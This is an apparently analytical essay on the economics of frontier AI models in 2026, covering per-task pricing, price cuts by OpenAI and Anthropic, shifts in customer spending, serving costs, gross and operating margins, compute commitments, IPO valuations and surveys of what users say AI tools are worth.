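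### The price of a finished task

In late 2025, Artificial Analysis spent $1,498 running its Intelligence Index tests on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with $1,201 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and $859 for GPT-5.1, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. Opus 4.5 used barely half as many tokens as Gemini, but it cost more to test because its price per token was higher.

The number of tokens needed for a task can also change from one model version to the next. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6 at identical token prices.

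In September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with input and output prices 20 percent lower than those of Opus 5. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports Anthropic's claim that typical work costs about 40 percent less, because the model also finishes tasks with fewer tokens. A larger cut in the price of stored input adds to the saving. The saving applies at the default level of reasoning effort, but at maximum effort Opus 5.5 costs more per task than Opus 5, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

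OpenAI now advertises its prices per task. In July it said that Luna matched the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6 percent of their cost per task (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026)). That is about a 17-fold fall in one year, somewhat slower than the 32-fold yearly pace implied by GPT-4's thousandfold fall. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) lists several comparisons between the September models and Claude. On a test of business workflows, GPT-6 Sol beat Opus 5 at 9 percent of its cost per task. On a programming test, it scored 68.8 percent against 69.9 for Fable 5, at about a fifth of the cost.

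OpenAI chose those tests and the effort settings, and it mostly compared its models with Claude models that Anthropic had already replaced or was replacing that day. In the only independent test available at launch, GPT-6 Sol was no more capable than its predecessor and Luna was slightly worse, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026). Woolf called GPT-6 Sol a "dud", though he found the version OpenAI released a week later comparable to Astra. On this evidence, the September 22 launch was mostly a price cut on quality that OpenAI already offered.

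The cheapest models remain far behind the best. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's low-cost Muse Ember a score of 36. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 but cost about fifty times as much per task as Ember, so it makes sense only for work that Ember can't do.

### What customers did

OpenAI won business from Anthropic while OpenAI's prices were falling. 凤凰网 reports that OpenRouter analyzed about 120,000 companies that use both providers' tools. Anthropic received three-quarters of these companies' spending on the two providers at the start of 2026 and about half in September. Since OpenAI's token prices had fallen more than Anthropic's, OpenAI's share of tokens must have risen even more than its share of spending.

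Ramp, a financial technology company that sees its customers' bills, found a similar but weaker shift. In mid-September its 70,000 business customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December, but by the end of that week Anthropic was narrowly ahead again. Ramp's customers are mostly fast-growing technology companies, and OpenRouter's include many AI start-ups, so both groups probably switch models more easily than most businesses.

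Price was only one of the reasons customers gave. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, said it switched between the two providers early in the year and moved mainly to OpenAI after GPT-5.6 came out. He estimated that OpenAI's models cost Retool about 20 percent less. He also objected to Anthropic's decision to keep data from Fable 5 for 30 days, because Retool's contracts promise customers that their data will be deleted. Anthropic later let some customers control the stored data. David Zhu, the head of the sales software company Reevo, wanted lower costs and less dependence on any one provider, but said his preference could change again. Other customers disliked the safety restrictions on Fable 5.

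Some customers still stayed with Anthropic because its models fit their work. Michael Szklarski, a co-founder of the video game company ReadyM, told the *Journal* that he preferred Fable 5.1 for work that needed the strongest model. But he was queuing for an Anthropic event partly to ask its engineers how to reduce his costs.

On Vercel's gateway, which gives customers access to many AI models, the average cost of a token fell to 43.3 percent of its April level by October, according to Woolf, while customers' total spending rose. The number of OpenAI tokens used nearly doubled while their value at list prices rose by about 15 percent, so the average price of an OpenAI token fell by roughly 40 percent. Some of that fall comes from customers choosing cheaper models and agents sending more stored input.

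If only price had changed, these figures would imply an elasticity of about −1.3, somewhat larger in size than the estimates from 2025. But OpenAI also released better models in those months, and the whole market was growing, so the response to price alone was probably smaller. Still, customers' use of AI seems to have grown about as fast as its price fell, or a little faster.

### Rivals closing the gap

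In the vertical model, a provider's markup shrinks when a rival's model comes closer in quality, so the largest cuts should come where rivals have caught up most. Luna's price cuts fit this prediction. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model released in April, cost 14 cents for input, 28 cents for output and 0.28 cents for stored input. On the example request, Luna cost 20 times as much as V4 Flash in June, four times as much after the July cut, and twice as much by late September. OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task, which Woolf reproduces, shows that without the 80 percent cut Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also names cheap Chinese models as a source of pressure on both American companies.

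The timing also points to rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic made Sonnet 5's launch price permanent eleven days after the Luna cut, and both companies released cheaper models within hours of each other on September 22. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Fortune that the companies were in "a price war that is driving down the price of AI" (Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*).

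At the top of the market, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to compete more on what agents' work costs than on headline prices. OpenAI charged the same $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1, though the models were about equally capable and in Bertrand's model OpenAI would have undercut its rival. However, Anthropic had lowered the price of Fable's stored input two days earlier, so an agent's request cost nearly twice as much on Astra. By November OpenAI had cut the cost of the example request to 6.8 cents, close to Fable 5.1's 6.5 cents.

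Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic also undercut it with Claude Opus 5.5, which cost 60 percent less for both input and output. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the new model as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. A provider without rivals might have held Opus 5.5 back to protect Fable's price, but Anthropic's customers could have moved to Astra, which OpenAI had just released.

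Pressure on prices had been building for years. Du estimates that the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized sellers to five.

### Cheaper serving

Anthropic and OpenAI both attribute their price cuts to lower costs. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5", and *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed its September cuts to better caching and inference (running a trained model). Du's breakdown of earlier price falls partly supports these explanations. Du attributes essentially all of the fall in costs to better software and model design and almost none to cheaper chips. But Du measures the contribution of software and design as whatever hardware prices leave unexplained, so it could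 include other influences.

The explanation is convincing for new models, which a provider can design to run more cheaply, but less convincing for Luna's price cut in July. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent five weeks after announcing it, without replacing the model. OpenAI reported two recent improvements in serving GPT-5.6, one that lowered the cost by 20 percent and another that made generating tokens more than 15 percent more efficient. Even if these gains don't overlap, together they save only about 30 percent.

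Suppose Luna's costs fell by that 30 percent and the new price of 20 cents still covers them. The cost at launch was then at most 29 cents, so at least 71 cents of the original $1 price was markup. If the launch markup was smaller, OpenAI now sells Luna's input below cost. In either case, most of the price cut came out of OpenAI's margin.

Lower costs also don't reach customers automatically. A provider with no close rival would keep much of the saving as profit, so when both companies pass savings on within weeks, competition is probably forcing them to. Cheaper serving made much of the September cuts affordable, but competition better explains why the companies made them.

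Computing capacity may affect prices as much as efficiency does. Anthropic's shortage in the spring gave it little reason to cut prices, but it could later have too much capacity. According to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026), Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to infrastructure over about a decade and must pay about 80 percent of it whether or not customers use the capacity. If a provider has idle chips it must pay for anyway, an extra request costs it little more than electricity, so even a very low price is better than no sale.

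### Growth before a stock listing

OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. In October 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic hoped to list as early as November and that OpenAI would probably follow in 2027. Both needed to persuade investors that they were worth more than $1 trillion. Peterson calculates that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion was about 20 times its yearly revenue at the time, and OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion was about 35 times. If investors kept valuing Anthropic at 20 times its revenue, an extra $1 billion of yearly revenue would add $20 billion to its value, even if it made no profit on those sales.

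This gives a provider a reason to accept thin margins for a while, but only if lower prices raise revenue. Vercel's figures suggest a modest rise in revenue, which would have impressed investors more than the change in profit. If OpenAI's revenue on the gateway grew by 15 percent while its tokens nearly doubled, its profit before training costs rose only if serving a token cost less than about a sixth of the old price, or if that cost fell at the same time.

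Providers that lower prices to win customers before a listing would be expected to raise them later. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly done the opposite. Anthropic kept Sonnet 5's temporary price. OpenAI's offer on GPT-5.6 Sol was due to last at least until November 21, but by then a newer Sol cost half the discounted price. Google's introductory price did have a scheduled rise, but its parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for two decades. The listings may have affected how far and how fast OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices, but Google used introductory pricing with no listing ahead of it.

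### What differing tastes would predict

If buyers' tastes supported prices, a provider would keep much of its markup after a rival caught up in quality. In Hotelling's model, if tastes are strong enough to keep both sellers in business, a leader that loses its entire quality lead loses less than half of its markup. Tastes also shouldn't change much in five weeks. An 80 percent price cut on an unchanged model is therefore hard to reconcile with strong tastes, unless the model had fallen well behind its rivals or OpenAI had set the launch price too high.

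A weaker version of the account fits better. Luna does work such as extracting data and classifying messages, where the customer rarely reads what the model writes, so style should matter least there and price should matter most. Subscribers read the answers themselves, and OpenAI left ChatGPT's subscription prices and usage budgets unchanged when it cut the prices of Luna and Terra in July. But it also reduced how much of the budget each request to those models used, so subscribers got more for the same fee. A provider would also hold the fee steady if subscribers stayed out of habit.

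The speed of the shift in spending is stronger evidence against the idea that taste explains business customers' choices. Customers attached to Claude's style would have tolerated a moderate price difference, but Anthropic's share of spending on the two providers fell from three-quarters to a half in about nine months. Some customers left because of the rules on data or because GPT-5.6 had cheaper tiers, which have little to do with how Claude writes.

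Some of Anthropic's premium remained after the cuts. At the end of September, an agent's request cost 3.4 cents on Opus 5.5 and 1.7 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol. A preference for Claude could explain the difference, but so could quality, since Opus 5.5 then led Artificial Analysis's ranking. If quality is the reason, the premium should shrink when OpenAI's second-tier model catches up, but much of it should remain if customers simply prefer Claude.

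## Whether prices cover the cost of serving and training models

A provider can sell every token for more than it costs to serve and still lose money, because the markup has to cover training, research, staff and the fees of companies that help sell the model.

### From markup to profit

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens, pays $2 to serve them and sells 2,000 trillion tokens a year. It takes in $10 billion and spends $4 billion on serving, so its gross margin is 60 percent. Training and research cost another $5 billion, and sales staff and offices cost $1 billion. Half of its sales go through cloud companies that keep a fifth of the money, which costs another $1 billion. Its costs total $11 billion, so it loses $1 billion.

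Long-term contracts for computing capacity can make the loss bigger. If the provider has promised to pay for enough chips to serve 3,000 trillion tokens, it owes $6 billion however much customers use, and it loses $3 billion.

| Tokens sold | Price per million | Revenue | Computing for customers | Training and research | Fees and other costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 trillion | $5 | $10 billion | $6 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | −$3 billion |
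| 3,000 trillion | $5 | $15 billion | $6 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| 3,000 trillion | $3 | $9 billion | $6 billion | $5 billion | $1.9 billion | −$3.9 billion |

Filling the idle chips makes the provider profitable. But if its rivals also have idle chips and all of them cut their prices to $3 to fill them, the provider loses more than before, even though it runs at full capacity and charges 50 percent more than its serving cost.

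### What the accounts count

Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Peterson. Cloud marketplaces handled 47 percent of that revenue and charged fees of about 16 percent on those sales, or 7.6 percent of Anthropic's total revenue. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as an expense. A company that counted only what the marketplace passed on would report less revenue from the same sales, so revenue comparisons between providers are rough.

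When Peterson wrote in early October 2026, there were only press reports that Anthropic had become profitable on an adjusted basis. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, provided detailed figures on October 26. The table compares Anthropic's first half of 2026, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, with OpenAI's 2025. Most of the OpenAI figures come from audited accounts seen by Zitron (2026) and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI's adjusted loss comes from 赵's *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report.

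| Measure | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $13.1 billion | Sales |
| Net result | −$80.7 billion | −$38.5 billion | All costs, including paper losses when investors' stakes rise in value |
| Operating result | −$0.7 billion | −$20.9 billion | Serving, training, research, sales and staff, including pay in shares |
| Adjusted result | +$1.6 billion | About −$8 billion | The same, without pay in shares and some other costs not paid in cash |

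The net losses have little to do with prices. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and $72.4 billion of its loss is an accounting charge for the rise in the notes' value. A similar charge explains most of OpenAI's loss. The adjusted results, by contrast, understate costs because they leave out staff pay in shares, which reduces existing owners' stakes. OpenAI's adjusted figure also leaves out computing that it used and paid for with credits from Microsoft. The operating result is the fairest of these measures, and by that measure Anthropic nearly broke even.

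Anthropic's adjusted margin rose from −13 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 19 percent in the second. It then fell to 11 percent in the third, on revenue of $16.8 billion, according to Bloomberg figures in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Computing is the largest cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the half-year, and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion. If all of that went on serving customers, Anthropic kept 52 percent of revenue after computing. The margin on serving was probably higher, because the computing figure probably includes training. In late 2025 Anthropic's computing cost more than its entire revenue, which would be strange if the figure covered only serving.

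OpenAI's accounts separate the cost of serving. In 2025 its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, which left a gross margin of 43 percent. The margin was 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33 percent a year earlier (The Decoder, *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*). OpenAI therefore charged more than its serving cost on average, but its gross profit that quarter was $2.2 billion and it spent $8.6 billion on research and development (张 2026, *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*). Its adjusted operating margin was −122 percent (The Decoder, *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*). In the second quarter its revenue grew by 18 percent to $6.7 billion, and its operating loss by about a third, from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion (CBINEWS 2026, *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧*, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*).

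OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, is higher than its gross margin. It reached 70 percent in October 2025, twice its January 2024 level, according to figures relayed by Fortune (2025). Free users probably explain much of the gap, since ChatGPT averaged 905 million weekly users in early 2026 and most of them paid nothing.

Under the Lerner rule, which links a seller's margin to how strongly buyers respond to price, the 39 percent gross margin corresponds to an elasticity of about −2.6 and the 70 percent compute margin to about −1.4. The OpenRouter estimates, near −1.1, imply margins of about 90 percent. Both reported margins are well below that, which is another reason to suspect that those estimates understate buyers' response to price. The comparison is loose because accounts report average costs, while the rule uses the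 cost of one more unit.

### Differentiation, scarcity or lower costs

Differentiation is one possible source of these margins. Another is scarce computing capacity, which can keep prices above cost even if every model is identical. Suppose that serving a million tokens costs $2, and that at a price of $2 customers want 150 trillion tokens a day but providers together can serve only 100 trillion. The price rises until customers want no more than 100 trillion, say at $5. Each provider then earns a markup of $3 per million tokens, and none can gain by undercutting the others because none has spare chips to serve more customers. If providers have to rent chips at the market rate, some of the markup may go to the chips' owners. A provider that signed a long contract before the shortage keeps more of it.

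There is good evidence of a compute shortage. OpenAI said in late 2025 that "demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic had its best adjusted margin in the spring of 2026, when Claude Code ran short of capacity. This is weak evidence that the shortage raised its margin, since Anthropic's models were also ahead of OpenAI's at the time.

Peterson forecasts roughly $100 billion a year in revenue for OpenAI by multiplying its 2025 revenue per unit of computing capacity by the capacity planned for the end of 2028. This assumes that a fivefold increase in capacity leaves revenue per unit unchanged. If scarcity supports today's prices, that much new capacity would push them down.

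A provider with lower costs than its rivals also earns a margin without differentiation, but only until they match its costs. Looking at hosts of the same open-weight model is one way to separate these sources of margin. Their products are nearly identical, so a large markup across all the hosts would point to scarcity. Any higher markup on closed models would have to come from differentiation or lower costs. Comparing two closed providers whose models sell equally well at the same price would help isolate the cost advantage, but that requires their costs per token, which they don't publish.

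A large data center opening in a month without major model releases would be a cleaner test of whether scarce computing capacity keeps prices up. If prices or margins fell soon afterwards, it would mean scarcity had been supporting them. If they held while chips sat idle, differentiation or costs would be the better explanation. Similarly, a rival's release tests whether a quality lead supports prices. Among sellers with similar costs, any markup that remains when chips are plentiful and a rival's model is equally good reflects taste or switching costs.

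Anthropic's third quarter is the closest thing so far to such a test, though an imperfect one. Its adjusted margin fell by eight points while its revenue grew by 45 percent. Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', along with Fable's data rules. The first explanation fits the view that the margin had depended on a quality lead. Most of Anthropic's own price cuts came in September, too late to explain much of the fall. But the margin also reflects spending on training, so it may have fallen because Anthropic trained more.

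### Capacity that providers must pay for

Both companies have responded to the shortage by promising to buy a lot of capacity. Tully counts seven Anthropic contracts worth $630 billion, of which about 70 percent, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Spread evenly over ten years, the non-cancellable part would cost $44 billion a year, about twice Anthropic's annualized computing spending in the second quarter and two-thirds of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Payments may start smaller and grow. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion.

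OpenAI is more exposed. 张 reports about $665 billion of irrevocable purchase commitments up to 2030. Spread over five years, that is $133 billion a year, or five times OpenAI's annualized second-quarter revenue. OpenAI has projected that it will spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in from 2026 to 2030, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Peterson.

Because of these contracts, Anthropic's recent cash flow is likely to be better than its future cash flow. In the first half of 2026, its free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and investment, was about $3.45 billion, or 21 percent of revenue. It spent only $482 million on equipment because it mostly rented. Tully notes that Anthropic is now starting to buy some of its own chips. It can draw on the $122 billion in cash and short-term investments it held before its stock listing, but its prices will eventually have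 to cover the cost.

### The revenue that investors are counting on

Peterson works backwards from what investors paid to the sales that would justify it. The calculation treats a company's price as the value today of all the cash it will ever produce:

price = sum over ten years of (revenue × cash margin) ÷ (1 + r)^t + value of all later years

Here t is the year and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors require. A dollar received in ten years is worth 25 cents today at a discount rate of 15 percent and 39 cents at 10 percent. The cash margin is the share of revenue left after serving, training, research, taxes and investment in capacity, so it is much lower than the gross margin.

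Peterson starts with OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, when its revenue was running at $24 billion a year, and Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, when its revenue was running at $47 billion. Peterson assumes that revenue grows at a steady rate for ten years, that the cash margin rises linearly from −10 percent to its mature level over that time, and that cash flow then grows by 2 percent a year. Peterson then calculates the revenue each company needs in year ten to justify its valuation.

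| Mature cash margin | Combined revenue needed, 15% discount rate | Combined revenue needed, 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1.68 trillion | $733 billion |
| 25% | $2.79 trillion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% | about $7.5 trillion | about $3.2 trillion |

Peterson's headline range for required revenue runs from $733 billion, with a 40 percent margin and the lower discount rate, to $2.79 trillion, with a 25 percent margin and the higher rate. Because both assumptions change, the range doesn't show how much each one matters. Cutting the margin from 40 to 25 percent raises the required revenue by about two-thirds at either discount rate. The bottom row applies the same formula to a 10 percent margin, which Peterson doesn't consider. At the 15 percent discount rate, the two companies would then need more than the $5 trillion that Peterson imagines the world spending on AI software and services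 in 2036.

For comparison, Peterson uses a simpler method to calculate cash margins for two established businesses. In fiscal 2025, the software company ServiceNow kept 34.5 percent of its revenue as cash, and the consultancy Accenture kept 15.6 percent. To reach a 40 percent margin, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to do better than a successful software company while also paying for new models every few months.

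About three-quarters of the value in Peterson's main case comes from cash received after year ten. That part of the forecast is most at risk if buyers stay attached only while a quality lead lasts. Halving the value of those later years raises the combined requirement from $2.79 trillion to about $4.56 trillion.

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its IPO on November 18, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*), more than its May valuation. Trading opened 34 percent higher the next day, and the company's value briefly passed $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At $2 trillion, Peterson's main case requires $3.12 trillion of yearly revenue from Anthropic alone, up from $1.47 trillion at the May valuation. Anthropic's faster sales since May make little difference,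 because even doubling the starting revenue lowers the required revenue by only 2 to 3 percent.

A high share price is weak evidence that margins will be high. Investors may be wrong, or may expect income from sources other than selling access to models. Peterson lists advertising, a share of the revenue from drugs that AI helps to discover, and stakes in companies that use AI. That income could justify the valuations even if tokens sold for close to cost.

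### What users say the services are worth

Consumers value AI far more than they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of American adult users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in return for a single random payment between $1 and $500. The average user needed $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. Across 115 million users, the March figure comes to $172 billion a year.

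The researchers put the providers' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 at $14.2 billion. Even if all of it had come from Americans, it would be about $10 a month per user, a twelfth of the average value. The revenue estimate is out of date but still roughly right. 张 reports that consumer subscriptions brought in about three-fifths of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, which would be about $16 billion a year at the second-quarter pace.

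Providers could not charge the average of $124.50, because the question was hypothetical and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The 12 percent of users who turned down even $500 also raise the average. The median user would have accepted about $11, just over half the $20 monthly price of ChatGPT Plus. The median for frequent users was about $37 higher than for occasional users. Raising the price for everyone would lose many users who place a low value on the service, so providers have to earn more from heavy users through expensive plans.

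The figures also measure the value of having any AI tool. A ChatGPT subscriber who would have to be paid $100 to go without AI might accept very little to switch to Gemini, and the smaller sum limits what OpenAI can charge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. People who used several tools didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues think may mean that the average user finds the tools interchangeable.

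Asking people how much money they would need to give up only their main service for a month, while keeping all the others, would measure pricing power more directly. Amounts close to zero would mean that competition can pass nearly all of the $172 billion on to users. Large amounts would mean that a provider could raise its price without losing most of its subscribers, although the reason might be habit or stored history as much as its model's quality or style.
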